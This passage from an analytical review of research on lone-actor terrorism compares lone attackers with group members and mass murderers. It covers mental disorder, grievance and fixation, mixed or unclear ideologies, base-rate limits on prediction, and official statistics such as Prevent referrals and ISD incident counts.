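Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, looked at combinations of traits in largely the same data. They pooled 68 of the terrorists with the 115 mass murderers and used cluster analysis to group similar cases, without including whether each person was a terrorist. They labelled the three resulting types of background stable, criminal and unstable. In the unstable cluster, 67% had a mental illness, 92% were under chronic stress and 52% were socially isolated. This cluster contained 44% of the mass murderers and 19% of the terrorists. Nearly half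 of the terrorists fell into the stable cluster, compared with 19% of the mass murderers.

Lone-actor terrorists were also better connected than mass murderers. Sixty per cent of the mass murderers belonged to a cluster with no recorded ties to other extremists, groups or propaganda, compared with 16% of the terrorists. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because a political cause usually comes with a movement, unlike most school shooters' motives.

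### How political is the violence?

No cluster contained only terrorists or only mass murderers. Clemmow and colleagues therefore favor studying both as lone attackers driven by grievance, and they argue that ideology in itself does not explain the differences. In their account, a person under strain looks for a story that makes sense of his grievance, and the story he finds depends on where he lives and whom he meets. One man might identify with earlier mass shooters and the fame or revenge they sought, while another, living near an extremist network, might take up jihadism. The second man can get to know other followers of his cause, and those contacts make it easier to prepare an attack.

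The overlap in backgrounds suggests that an attacker's psychiatric history is a poor guide to whether he will kill for a cause. The cause may still be more than a pretext. An ideology that determines whom a man meets, how he prepares and whom he attacks affects the violence, even if it did not create his wish to hurt people.

The samples also differ in how much violence was required for inclusion. The mass murderers had all killed at least four people, but someone could qualify as a lone-actor terrorist by planning an attack. Clemmow and colleagues found that 82% of the terrorists and 58% of the mass murderers belonged to a cluster whose members often revealed their grievances or intentions beforehand. Some of that difference may arise because people who talk about their plans are more likely to be caught before they kill anyone.

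Officials' decisions about what counts as terrorism can affect the comparison too. In May 2016 a man stabbed passengers at Grafing station near Munich, killing one, and reportedly shouted "Allahu akbar". The authorities ruled out terrorism because he was mentally disturbed. If researchers follow decisions like this, they remove some of the most disturbed attackers from the terrorist sample and may add them to a sample of non-political killers. Terrorists will then look mentally healthier and their violence more purely political.

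Some cases do not fit any category. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* is a case study of a shooting at Aarhus University in Denmark, whose perpetrator had several grievances, a long history of rejection, violent fantasies and a grandiose personality. He also seems to have become depressed in the months before the attack, but the surviving evidence is not enough to determine how much that contributed.

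### Did the disorder cause the attack?

A disorder can cause terrorist involvement only if it comes first, and it often does. Gill and colleagues report that in the vast majority of the British cases with a disorder, the diagnosis came before any terrorist activity. Sarma and colleagues pooled nine samples totaling 335 people and found that 27.8% had mental health difficulties before they became involved or before the authorities detected them. All but one of the studies showed only that the difficulties came before detection, by which time a person may have been involved for years.

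Even a disorder that clearly came first may have played no part. Discrimination and isolation, for example, could make a man both depressed and receptive to extremism. Treating his depression would then help him but might not make an attack less likely. Most of the researchers whose work Sarma and colleagues reviewed regard disorder as at most one of many background vulnerabilities. In their view, it may weaken someone's judgement or resilience but seldom triggers violence by itself.

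In some cases, symptoms seem to have mattered more directly. Two months before Esteban Santiago-Ruiz killed five people at Fort Lauderdale airport in January 2017, he went to an FBI office and said the government was controlling his mind and making him watch Islamic State videos. After his arrest, he said he had acted for the Islamic State. His delusions may have influenced him far more than any commitment to the group, although his own changing accounts are the main evidence for either.

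The best evidence that symptoms can drive extremist beliefs comes from a French psychiatric unit for radicalised adolescents, which Kasinathan and Parsons describe. Four of its 20 patients were psychotic. Their attempts to convert others to radical beliefs intensified with their symptoms, and both faded gradually on antipsychotic medication. None of the four had been in contact with a member of a terrorist organisation. This is stronger evidence than a diagnosis in a dead attacker's file because the doctors could watch beliefs and symptoms change together. But there were only four patients and no untreated comparison group, and the change was in their preaching rather than in violence. The other 16 were not psychotic, and many of them had experienced violence at home or other family trauma.

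Psychosis may therefore contribute directly to some lone attacks. There is much less reason to think that common disorders such as depression do, because research has not shown that lone attackers have them more often than other people.

### Why a disorder predicts so little

Even a disorder that did cause some attacks would be nearly useless for predicting them, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that a country of 50 million adults has 10 lone attackers a year (an invented number), and that 36% of the attackers and 29.2% of all adults have a disorder. The yearly figures would then be as follows.

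| Adults | Number in the country | Lone attackers a year | Chance of attacking in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any disorder | 14.6 million | 3.6 | 1 in 4.1 million |
| Without a disorder | 35.4 million | 6.4 | 1 in 5.5 million |
| With schizophrenia (1% of adults, 8.5% of attackers) | 500,000 | 0.85 | 1 in 590,000 |

In this example, people with schizophrenia are about nine times as likely as other adults to carry out an attack. A police force that watched all 500,000 of them for a year would still expect to find fewer than one of the ten attackers.

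Even a much better indicator would fail. A test that correctly identified 99% of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 500,000 people to find 10 attackers, or about one attacker per 50,000 people flagged. No real indicator comes close to this accuracy. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow and colleagues found that about a fifth of respondents from the general public had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, and 7% had met members of an extremist group face to face. The sample was not representative, but the true shares would have to be thousands of times smaller for either behaviour to single out attackers.

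The calculation is different for someone who has already threatened violence or started gathering weapons, because he belongs to a far smaller and more dangerous population. His psychiatric history may help professionals assess him, for example by showing whether he believes the intended victim is persecuting him. Clemmow and colleagues recommend asking whether a factor is relevant in the particular case, not just whether it is present. Two widely used assessment tools for extremists, the VERA-2R and the ERG22+, include items on mental disorder, but Sarma and colleagues note that the evidence for including these items is contested.

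Treating a diagnosis as a warning sign can also harm the millions of people who have one and will never attack anybody. Some may avoid treatment if they expect a doctor to regard them as a possible terrorist. Kasinathan and Parsons advise clinicians to look for and promptly treat psychosis and depression in radicalised adolescents, but warn that stigmatising programmes can alienate young people further and add to their grievances.

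## What part do personal grievance and fixation play?

In most studies, more than half of lone attackers have no recorded mental disorder, so a diagnosis can't explain most lone attacks. Threat assessors, who judge whether a particular person is likely to attack somebody, look instead at whether that person feels wronged and how far the feeling has taken over their life. Two widely quoted studies found a grievance, or a fixation, in about four in five attackers. But researchers have looked for grievance and fixation mostly in people who acted alone, and it is far from clear that members of terrorist groups have them less often.

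### Conviction, fixation and delusion

A grievance is a person's sense of having been wronged, combined with a desire to see the wrong put right or avenged. Ebbrecht (2025), in *Lone-Actor Grievance-Fueled Violence*, describes it as a mixture of blame and strong feelings such as anger or humiliation. Losing a job becomes a grievance only when the man who lost it decides that somebody treated him unjustly. The wrong can be personal or concern a group he identifies with, and lone attackers often feel both.

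Fixation is a preoccupation with a person or cause so intense that work, relationships and daily life deteriorate. That deterioration distinguishes it from strong political conviction. An activist can campaign against abortion every week for forty years and keep her job, marriage and friends.

Meloy and Rahman (2024), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence*, describe three things that can drive a fixation. One is a delusion, which usually comes with a psychotic illness and which other people generally do not share. Another is an obsession, an intrusive thought that the person would usually rather be rid of. The third, and in their view the most common, is an extreme overvalued belief. Others in the person's culture or subculture hold it too, but he relishes and defends it, and it becomes more rigid over time. One of their examples is Timothy McVeigh's belief that the federal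 government had deliberately murdered the 76 people who died at the end of the 1993 siege in Waco, Texas. Many people in the American militia movement believed the same, and McVeigh bombed Oklahoma City two years to the day after the siege ended.

The case of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, shows how hard these categories can be to separate. He believed that Muslims were taking over Europe, a political belief he shared with many others. He also believed he was a knight in a revived Templar order and designed his own uniform, but investigators found no sign that the order existed. One pair of court-appointed psychiatrists concluded that he was psychotic, a second pair concluded that he was not, and the court sided with the second. Meloy and Rahman classify his belief about Muslims as extreme and overvalued. Ebbrecht describes a psychological case study that starts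 instead from a personal grievance. According to that study, Breivik suffered repeated blows to his idealised self-image while growing up and came to blame multiculturalist politicians for them.

Rahman, Hartz and colleagues (2020) found in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* that forensic psychiatrists largely agreed when they sorted fictional offenders into the three categories. Fictional cases are easier to sort than real ones because someone wrote each to fit a category. In *Pathological Fixation on Shared Beliefs*, however, Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025) reviewed two decades of publications and found that researchers blur the distinctions between extreme, overvalued and delusion-like beliefs, and that psychiatrists and social scientists use the terms differently. The requirement that other people share the belief has probably also become easier to meet, since almost any idea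 now has a following online.

### From an injury to a cause

Theories of how a personal injury turns into a political attack differ in detail, but most include roughly the same steps.

A personal grievance starts with a loss or a humiliation. *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence* (Brooks and Barry-Walsh, 2022) describes the injury as a threat to a psychological need, such as belonging, identity or independence. Ebbrecht distinguishes neglect by family or partners, denial of legal rights, and contempt from a wider community. He suggests that each can make a person feel invisible, and that public violence is a way of forcing others to notice them.

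The next step is blaming someone. Some men look for a culprit after a rejection that others would put down to bad luck. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* suggests that personality affects how men respond, because humiliation hurts more if a man is narcissistic and feels entitled to high status.

The man then becomes preoccupied with the wrong. He seeks out information that confirms his view, ignores what contradicts it and starts to divide people into those for and against him. As he withdraws from friends, family or work, he loses contact with the people most likely to talk him out of it.

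At some point he may come to see his own misfortune as part of a larger political injustice with a known enemy. Meloy and Rahman think this can make him feel better at first, because it explains what happened to him and brings him company online. Over time he may come to think of himself as a soldier rather than a victim. Meloy told Justice Trends, a criminal justice magazine, that in a study of 125 lone-actor terrorists, fixation on a cause typically came before this change of identity.

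The last step is the decision to act. Threat assessors use the term "last resort" behaviour when someone's words or actions show that he sees no alternative to violence. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, a loss in love or at work often triggers this behaviour. Meloy and Rahman see the pattern in Lee Harvey Oswald, who tried to win back his estranged wife the day before he shot President Kennedy in 1963. She refused, and he left his wedding ring in a cup on the dresser.

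Brooks and Barry-Walsh compare two attacks in New Zealand supermarkets in 2021 by men who had suffered losses and blamed others. Only one of them, Ahamed Samsudeen, attached his anger to a political cause, which shows that doing so is a separate step from forming a grievance. In May, Luke Lambert stabbed four people in Dunedin. His mother had died in 2018, he had run out of money, and he had crashed the car he was living in. Shortly before the attack, the store had declined his bank card. Nobody found an ideological motive. In September, Samsudeen stabbed seven people in Auckland. He had arrived from Sri Lanka with a history of trauma, was lonely and depressed, and thought the world unjust. He found Islamic State material online, and years in custody and the government's attempt to revoke his visa made him angrier. Officials called his attack terrorism within hours.

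The order of the steps is uncertain. Brooks and Barry-Walsh summarise the model behind the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Grievance-fuelled violence* (2023) as starting with unstable living conditions, which social rejection makes worse. Anger and rumination follow, and violence results if the person also wants revenge. In this model, isolation helps cause the preoccupation as well as resulting from it.

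Some attackers also skip steps. Ebbrecht describes a study by Joel Capellan and Alexei Anisin of 306 lone shooters, 45 of whom had an ideological motive. The ideological shooters typically combined a group grievance with either mental disturbance or long-running strain, and neither combination included a sudden crisis. So a triggering loss like Oswald's is apparently not necessary. The sequence is also of little use for prediction, because researchers reconstruct it from the lives of people who attacked. Many other people lose a job, blame someone and brood about it for years without hurting anybody, and Brooks and Barry-Walsh concede that nobody knows what combination of factors leads a person to violence.

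### From assassins to "grievance-fuelled" violence

This way of thinking began with research on attacks against public figures. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, working with the US Secret Service, studied 83 people who had attacked a prominent American public figure since 1949 or had approached one intending to. They reported in 1999 that the 83 shared no common profile and that few had directly threatened their target beforehand. They advised investigators to look for behaviour that leads towards an attack, such as researching a target or acquiring a weapon.

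Researchers have found that people who attack politicians often have no political aim. John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981, is the standard example. He was fixated on the actress Jodie Foster and hoped that a "historical deed" would win her respect. A jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, though Meloy and Rahman doubt that he was deluded, since he knew that Foster did not love him.

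In Britain, the psychiatrists Paul Mullen, David James and colleagues studied people who pursued or attacked members of the royal family and European politicians. Many were seriously mentally ill, and many had an intensely personal cause. In *The role of grievance in fatal family violence*, Cooper, Pathé and McEwan (2022) trace the interest in lone attackers' grievances to studies like these. The British research led to the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which opened in London in 2006. Police officers and mental health staff there work together to assess people who send alarming letters or turn up at palaces, and to get those who are ill into treatment.

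Australia and New Zealand later set up similar centres and extended their work from people fixated on public figures to other potential lone attackers. Michele Pathé and colleagues, who described the Queensland centre in 2018, helped establish the term "lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence". It covers lone terrorists, assassins, and people who attack a school or workplace.

Researchers developed the ideas of grievance and fixation by studying people who pursued a private cause, many of them ill and isolated, and had no reason to test the ideas on members of an organisation. The ideas also fit much non-political violence. Cooper and colleagues examined 38 killings within families and judged 20 of them grievance-fuelled. If a man who kills his wife for leaving him also counts, having a grievance does not distinguish lone terrorists from other killers.

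### Two figures of about 80%

The first widely quoted figure, that 79% of active shooters in the United States had a grievance, comes from a 2018 FBI study by James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun. An active shooter is someone who is killing or trying to kill people with a gun in a populated place. Of the 63 shooters in the study, from attacks between 2000 and 2013, 50 appeared to have acted on a grievance, most often about how someone had treated them personally or at work. The shooters had an average of 3.6 stressors, such as money or marriage problems, in the year before the attack. With 63 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 79% figure is about 68% to 88%. Few of these shooters were terrorists, so the figure is weak evidence about political violence.

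The second figure, that 81% of 377 attackers showed pathological fixation, comes from *Cognitive-affective drivers of fixation in threat assessment* (2021), also by Meloy and Rahman. They combined existing cases of mass and lone-actor attacks into one dataset. Fixation is one of the 18 items in the TRAP-18, a checklist Meloy developed for assessing possible lone terrorists, and is usually the first of the checklist's eight warning behaviours to appear.

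Neither figure has a comparison group, so neither shows how common grievances or fixations are among similar people who never attacked. Anyone who plans an attack for months will also leave evidence of thinking about it a lot, and a researcher who already knows the outcome may read that as fixation. Kupper and Meloy found fixation among the most frequent warning behaviours in manifestos by 30 lone offenders, but we would expect people who write manifestos to be preoccupied with something.

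Grievance is even harder to measure. Ebbrecht points out that few studies of lone actors examine it directly, although researchers agree that it is important. They usually record events such as bullying or dismissal and then use grievance to explain how those events led to violence. Sometimes they have to assume the grievance. Cooper and colleagues attributed one to ten school killers whose case reports did not establish it, because other school killers had had one. They are open about this, but such assumptions mean that a high rate of grievance can partly reflect what researchers expected to find.

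The better studies compare attackers with people who did not attack. Meloy and Rahman cite several in which the TRAP-18 checklist distinguished violent from non-violent people, including jihadists in Germany and anti-government "sovereign citizens" in North America. These results support using the checklist to identify dangerous people, but they don't show whether a dangerous person is more likely to act alone or in a group.

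### The disordered and the compelled

In 2014, the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko proposed two main types of lone-actor terrorist. The "disconnected-disordered" type has a grievance, few social ties, a psychological disorder and often some experience with weapons. The "caring-compelled" type feels other people's suffering so strongly that he believes he personally has to stop or avenge it.

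McCauley and Moskalenko's first type draws on their earlier comparison of the assassins in Fein and Vossekuil's study with 41 American school attackers. The two samples had four things in common: grievance, depression, experience with weapons and a personal crisis they call "unfreezing", in which losing a job, a partner or a sense of safety can leave a person with less to lose and more open to new attachments. Ebbrecht reports that they found such a crisis in 98% of the school attackers.

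Vera Zasulich fits the second description. In 1878 she shot and wounded the governor of St Petersburg because he had ordered the flogging of a political prisoner. Her grievance was on someone else's behalf, and she had spent years among revolutionaries.

If both types exist, they probably act alone for different reasons. Other militants might well turn away a disconnected and disordered man, but they would have less reason to refuse someone who is sociable, stable and devoted to the cause. The second type may act alone because he wants secrecy, or because no nearby group would do what he wants.

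McCauley and Moskalenko's work does not show how common each type is. They inferred the first type from people who were mostly not terrorists, and the second rests largely on individual cases. A study of 125 lone terrorists, described by Ebbrecht, gives some support to the idea that many are not disordered. Its researchers identified four routes to violence, and the attackers were markedly impulsive, distressed or mentally ill on only one of them. That fits the second type, but stable attackers are not necessarily moved by other people's suffering.

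### Do group members have fewer grievances?

No published study seems to have measured fixation in the same way among lone attackers and group members. The claim that lone attackers are more fixated therefore has much less support than the claim that they more often have a mental disorder, for which there are at least seven direct comparisons.

Schuurman and Carthy come closest to comparing grievances. Three of their measures cover possible sources or signs of grievance and fixation, though they did not rate either directly.

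| Measure | Lone actors | Group members | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive life events | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 47 of 56 (83.9%) | .59 |
| Perceived excessive use of force by the state | 7 of 36 (19.4%) | 6 of 45 (13.3%) | .46 |
| Abandoned education, among those in it | 8 of 25 (32.0%) | 14 of 34 (41.2%) | .47 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to show that the two kinds of attacker are alike. For disruptive life events, the odds ratio is about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.5, so a large difference in either direction remains possible. Schuurman and Carthy found that lone actors were considerably more isolated, but this is evidence of fixation only if the fixation caused the isolation. Some of these men may have been friendless long before they adopted a cause.

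*Comparing the Different Behavioral Outcomes of Extremism* (Knight, Keatley and Woodward, 2022) used 40 case studies to compare violent and non-violent extremists who acted alone or in groups. According to Schuurman and Carthy, the violent lone actors seemed to have lower self-esteem and more sexual frustration than the violent group members, though their beliefs and attitudes overlapped considerably. Low self-esteem and frustration could feed a personal grievance, but the comparison involved only 9 lone actors and 15 group members.

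Grievance is also likely to be common inside groups. *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence* (Sakstrup and Bartusevičius, 2024) reports that a group's sense of injustice was related to political violence across 18 African countries. Such injustices are often personal as well. The Provisional IRA gained many recruits after British soldiers shot dead 13 unarmed people in Derry on Bloody Sunday in 1972, and the killings were both a political and a personal wrong to the victims' relatives and friends.

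One reply is that group members' grievances are more often shared, and that the group shapes them. Leaders and comrades settle who is to blame and which targets are acceptable. A member who wants to kill his former boss has to persuade the others that doing so would help the cause, whereas a lone attacker can choose a target because of a private grudge. This seems plausible, and it would explain why personal motives stand out more in lone attacks even if group members have just as many. But nobody has tested it by measuring the grievances of both kinds of attacker.

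Lone attackers also take many of their grievances from movements, which weakens the contrast. Ebbrecht summarises work by Stefan Malthaner and colleagues on why lone attacks come in waves. Sometimes people who have never met respond to the same event, such as when a Danish newspaper published cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, and sometimes an attacker presents himself as following earlier attackers. In both cases, the attacker shares his grievance with thousands of other people.

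Fixation would be harder to compare between lone and group attackers, because its definition depends on a person's life deteriorating. A man who leaves his job and stops seeing his family to work on a bomb alone looks fixated, but if he does so to join an underground cell, he may look merely committed, because the cell gives him new colleagues and duties. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether to count the second case as fixation, and that decision could create or remove a difference between the two groups.

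Grievance would be easier to compare between people who acted alone and people who acted in groups, because professionals in England and Wales assess both with the ERG22+. This assessment for convicted extremists includes an item on the need to redress injustice and express grievance. Comparing the ratings on that item would be a fairer test than any study so far, although an offender's explanation of his motives after conviction may differ from what drove him at the time.

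## Are lone attackers' ideologies more idiosyncratic?

No published study seems to have rated the beliefs of lone attackers and group members on the same scale, so it is hard to check whether lone attackers deserve their reputation for idiosyncratic politics. Some evidence suggests that attackers with weak ties to a movement more often have no clear ideology. The claim that lone attackers mix doctrines more often relies mostly on expert judgement, and the evidence on beliefs that nobody else holds consists of little more than individual cases.

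### Mixed, unclear or unique

A person's beliefs are mixed if they combine ideas from several doctrines or movements. Solomon Henderson, who killed a fellow student at his Nashville high school in January 2025, had taken up neo-Nazi ideas. He was also linked to the True Crime Community, an online subculture that idolises mass killers, according to *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation.

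An attacker's beliefs may be thin, meaning he has few political ideas, or unclear, meaning nobody can establish what he believed. Lord Anderson (2025) writes in *Lessons for Prevent* that Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024, was "not motivated by any clear ideology". Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania the same month, had reportedly searched online for places where either Trump or Joe Biden would be speaking. *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a mix of personal issues as more likely than a political motive, but Crooks's case remains unclear.

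Beliefs unique to one person are much rarer, though Kaczynski's came close. He thought industrial technology was enslaving people and ruining nature, and argued this in a manifesto of some 35,000 words. His beliefs were detailed and clear, and no established movement shared his programme. But he took many of his ideas from published authors, and his ideology is less idiosyncratic now than when he was posting bombs because he has since gained admirers. Breivik's belief in his own Templar order is closer to being unique.

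An ideology is fully idiosyncratic only if one person assembled it and it matches no movement's doctrine. Some mixed ideologies meet this definition. Official statistics and press reports often group attackers who have no ideology with those who have mixed ones, but attackers without an ideology don't meet the definition.

### Personal frustration and borrowed ideas

In 2010 Ramón Spaaij observed that lone attackers tend to create their own ideologies by combining personal frustrations with wider political, social or religious aims, but that many borrow ideas from extremist movements.

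In 2010 Joseph Stack flew a small plane into a tax office in Austin, Texas, after a long dispute over his taxes, the breakdown of his marriage and the suspension of his business. Hostility to federal taxes has a long history in American anti-government movements, but Stack's quarrel with the tax agency was personal.

Groups have reasons to press their members towards a shared doctrine. A member who follows his own theory may kill people whom the group's supporters care about. Leaders lose authority if anyone can reinterpret the cause. Doctrinal disputes can split an organisation, and a disgruntled faction may talk to the police.

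A lone attacker has no group pressing him to conform to its ideology. As Neumann (2026) points out in *The New Grey Zone*, a lone jihadist can borrow from the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hamas at once and ignore the differences between them. A member of any of the three could expect trouble for doing so. Causation might also run the other way, with some people acting alone because no group will accept their unusual views.

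### Attackers without a clear motive

The best quantitative evidence comes from *The Challenge of Detecting Ideologically Unattached Terrorists* (McBride and Hagy, 2024), which used CNA's database of attackers. The database then held 320 attackers, none of them Islamist, and the paper found no clear ideology for 68 (21%). It also examined whether attackers had "leaked", or revealed their intentions beforehand. The narrow measure of leakage counts explicit warnings and social media posts around the time of the attack. The broad measure also counts signs such as extremist symbols or an obsessive interest in mass violence.

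| Ideology | Attackers | Average affiliation | Leakage, narrow | Leakage, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear extremist ideology | 252 | Highest | 36.5% | 66.7% |
| None: another motive, such as money, revenge or mental illness | 24 | Middle | 25.0% | 45.8% |
| No public information | 44 | Lowest | 6.8% | 27.3% |

The result for the 44 attackers in the bottom row is weak. CNA scored affiliation from 20 variables on how isolated or connected a person was, using the same press and court reports that it used to identify ideology. If those reports contain little about a man, he will seem to have neither a cause nor any contacts. McBride and Hagy reply that similar proportions of all three categories killed or injured someone, and that deadlier attacks get more coverage, but this is only indirect evidence that the records were equally good. A man's ties are also one of the main clues to his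 ideology, so someone with neo-Nazi beliefs but no ties to others may be harder to classify than a member of a neo-Nazi group.

The result for the 24 is sounder, because researchers had found a motive for each of them. But it isn't very surprising that people who attack for money or revenge have weaker ties to extremists. Part of the difference may also come from environmental and animal-rights extremists, who have a clear ideology and, according to CNA, tend to be highly affiliated.

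More importantly, none of the 68 was included in the sample because his beliefs were strange. CNA's result supports the claim that unaffiliated attackers more often lack a clear ideology, but it is not evidence about whether those who have one are more likely to have made it up themselves.

### Neumann's "grey zone"

Peter Neumann, a terrorism scholar at King's College London, makes the broadest case that lone attacks and mixed beliefs are linked, drawing on published research and 2024 interviews with officials in six European countries. He argues that because of the internet, people no longer need to join a group, and those who act without one can assemble a justification from whatever they find, including earlier attackers' manifestos. Far-right forums, for example, overlap with those of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

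Neumann thinks this has produced a grey zone between political terrorism and violence that comes mainly from psychological problems, immaturity or personal grievance. He rejects the fashionable label "nihilistic terrorism". On most definitions terrorism has a political or ideological motive, so it can't also be nihilistic, and many of these attackers do use political ideas, if only in fragments.

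His explanation is plausible, but he gives no count of mixed-ideology attacks for any period, so it is unclear how much more common they have become. He also does not show that the trends he describes occur in the same people. Lone attacks, reported mental illness and mixed beliefs could all have increased across Europe even if attackers with mixed beliefs were no more isolated or mentally ill than other attackers. The officials he interviewed know many cases first-hand, but they may best remember the ones that baffled them.

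### What officials count

The most detailed official figures come from Prevent, the British government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. Teachers, police officers, relatives and others can refer someone to it. The police assess each referral and pass some to a local panel called Channel, which decides whether to adopt the case, usually to offer support. Figures for the year to March 2025 come from the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), and those for the year to September 2025 come from STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. The two periods overlap by six months.

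| Type of concern | Referrals, year to March 2025 | Adopted by Channel | Referrals, year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideology | 4,917 (56%) | 7% | 56% |
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 (21%) | 34% | – |
| Islamist | 870 (10%) | 26% | 860 (8%) |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, no other ideology | 469 (5%) | 27% | 818 (8%) |
| Multiple ideologies, none dominant | 424 (5%) | 25% | 353 (3%) |

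Channel adopted only 7% of the referrals in this 56%, which suggests that most of them concerned people who were not being radicalised. The figure is therefore weak evidence that extremists no longer have ideologies, although commentators sometimes quote it that way. Among the cases Channel did adopt, 57% involved right-wing or Islamist extremism and only 7% multiple ideologies. The Children's Commissioner for England counted 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025, more than half the total, and a 13-year-old's political views may be undeveloped simply because of his age.

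The person who makes the referral initially chooses the type of concern. Officers may change it if they learn more, so the published figures mix first impressions, such as a teacher's, with considered assessments. News coverage also affects the number of referrals. Referrals for fascination with violence rose from 82 in the last quarter of 2024 to 279 in the first quarter of 2025, when Rudakubana's case came to court. In its *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the Home Office attributes the continuing rise to greater awareness of the risk, but it takes the large share of referrals without an ideology as a sign of an "increasingly fragmented ideological landscape".

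In the United States, the FBI's list of domestic threats has long included a residual category for agendas that can combine personal grievances with political beliefs. In 2025 federal officials also began to use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes by people who hate society at large and want it to collapse. ISD, which is not a government body, publishes its own counts. For 2025 it recorded 74 attacks and foiled plots:

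- 32 had no identifiable driver
- 16 were nihilistic
- 7 came from a grievance against particular people or groups
- 6 were Islamist
- 13 had other motives, none of which accounted for more than three incidents

ISD's analysts assign these categories from press reports, court documents and their own monitoring of extremists online. They put some cases under "unknown" because they lacked information and others because the attacker's motives seemed muddled, so not all of the 32 had strange or empty beliefs.

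Neither set of figures can show whether lone attackers differ from group members. Prevent's categories describe people someone was worried about, few of whom will attack anyone, and do not separate loners from group members. ISD found that only 12 of the 92 people in its cases had links to a specific group, but its totals by ideology do not separate those 12 from the rest.

### Loyal followers who act alone

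Many lone attackers have recognisable beliefs. Schuurman and Carthy write that most have ties to a wider extremist movement, often online, and draw inspiration from it. They cite earlier work for this claim when defining their terms, but do not test it. Their sample would have been a poor test because they selected only right-wing extremists and jihadists. The claim does fit with the outside encouragement that Schuurman and colleagues found in most of their cases.

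All six Islamist cases in ISD's count involved supporters of the Islamic State and its doctrine. At least two of the suspects, an 18-year-old in Texas and a 19-year-old in Michigan, had no known contact with the organisation. A person can adopt a movement's ideas largely unchanged without being known to anyone in it.

A larger dataset points the same way. *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Patterns, Lethality, and Policy Imperatives*, by Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir, covers 923 lone-actor attacks in 64 countries between 2010 and 2024 and leaves only 18 (2%) ideologically unclassified. However, Cengiz and Karademir had excluded attacks without an identifiable ideology, so the figure was bound to be low. They also labelled the attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories, about half of the total, as ethnonationalist because of where they happened. Both choices weaken the evidence, but the data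 still show that many lone attacks have a conventional motive.

An attacker can be linked to a well-known ideology without holding its beliefs deeply. An analyst quoted by Brooks and Barry-Walsh doubted how deeply Ahamed Samsudeen, the Auckland supermarket attacker, held the Islamic State's religious views. Samsudeen glorified the group's violence, but he left no manifesto and had no connection to a jihadist network.

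### New beliefs or new labels?

Some of the apparent shift in beliefs may result from officials repeatedly changing how they categorise them. According to the Home Office's user guide to the Prevent statistics (2024), the department used to publish four broad types of concern, including "mixed, unstable or unclear", which it later split up. One of the resulting categories, "conflicted", still combined people who mixed ideologies, people who switched between them and people with no coherent ideology. Case officers and analysts had to choose a "best fit" when categories in different databases or years did not match. A new database introduced another set of categories in May 2024, and the Home Office warns against simple comparisons with earlier years.

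Australia's security service has changed its terms too. Brooks and Barry-Walsh note that it no longer uses "left-wing" and "right-wing" extremism as general labels, and now divides violent extremism into religiously motivated and ideologically motivated kinds.

Even with fixed categories, an attack's classification depends on the rule for applying them. ISD classified two attacks as nihilistic, Henderson's and one by a Colorado teenager who had also engaged with neo-Nazi ideas, because neither seemed intended to advance a white supremacist goal. If ISD had classified them by the attackers' interests instead, it would have counted five white supremacist incidents rather than three. An article in Lawfare argues that such decisions depend on whether an analyst gives more weight to an attacker's stated intent or to how psychologically credible that intent is, and that data alone cannot settle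 the matter.

Relabelling probably isn't the whole explanation. The Home Office designed its current categories after consulting frontline staff, who presumably had cases that did not fit the old ones. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) also reports a growing share of referrals without a clear, dominant ideology, although it warns that local areas may be deciding borderline cases inconsistently. Official guidance can also change which cases people refer. The Home Secretary's 2026 letter responding to *Lessons for Prevent* cites guidance from that February, which says a referral does not require a clear ideology. The guidance came too late to affect the figures above, but it may well raise later ones.

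### When nobody speaks for the attacker

A lone attacker's beliefs can also look idiosyncratic because no organisation has explained them. When a group claims an attack, it usually gives its reasons, and researchers can attribute those reasons to everyone who took part. Some of the attackers may have joined for a friend's sake or held beliefs that would have embarrassed their leaders, but few people ask. After a lone attack, journalists and investigators go through the attacker's posts, search history and notebooks, and most people's politics would look muddled if examined that closely.

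In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. ISD attributes the attack to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring children into the world. Philosophers have defended this view in print and it has a following online, though it seemed a bizarre motive for a bombing. Anti-natalism had no armed organisation to issue statements in its name.

For a fair comparison, researchers would need to code group members' private writings, such as seized letters and messages, in the same way as lone attackers' writings, without knowing who had acted alone. If group members' private beliefs were just as mixed, the apparent difference would come from organisations speaking on their members' behalf.

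Some groups also have official doctrines as strange as any lone attacker's. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the apocalyptic Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Order of Nine Angles combines neo-Nazism with Satanism. The Zizians, a small American group, combined militant veganism with their own theory about the two halves of the brain. These beliefs are not strictly idiosyncratic, because several people share them, but they show that a group can enforce agreement on ideas that hardly any outsider would accept.

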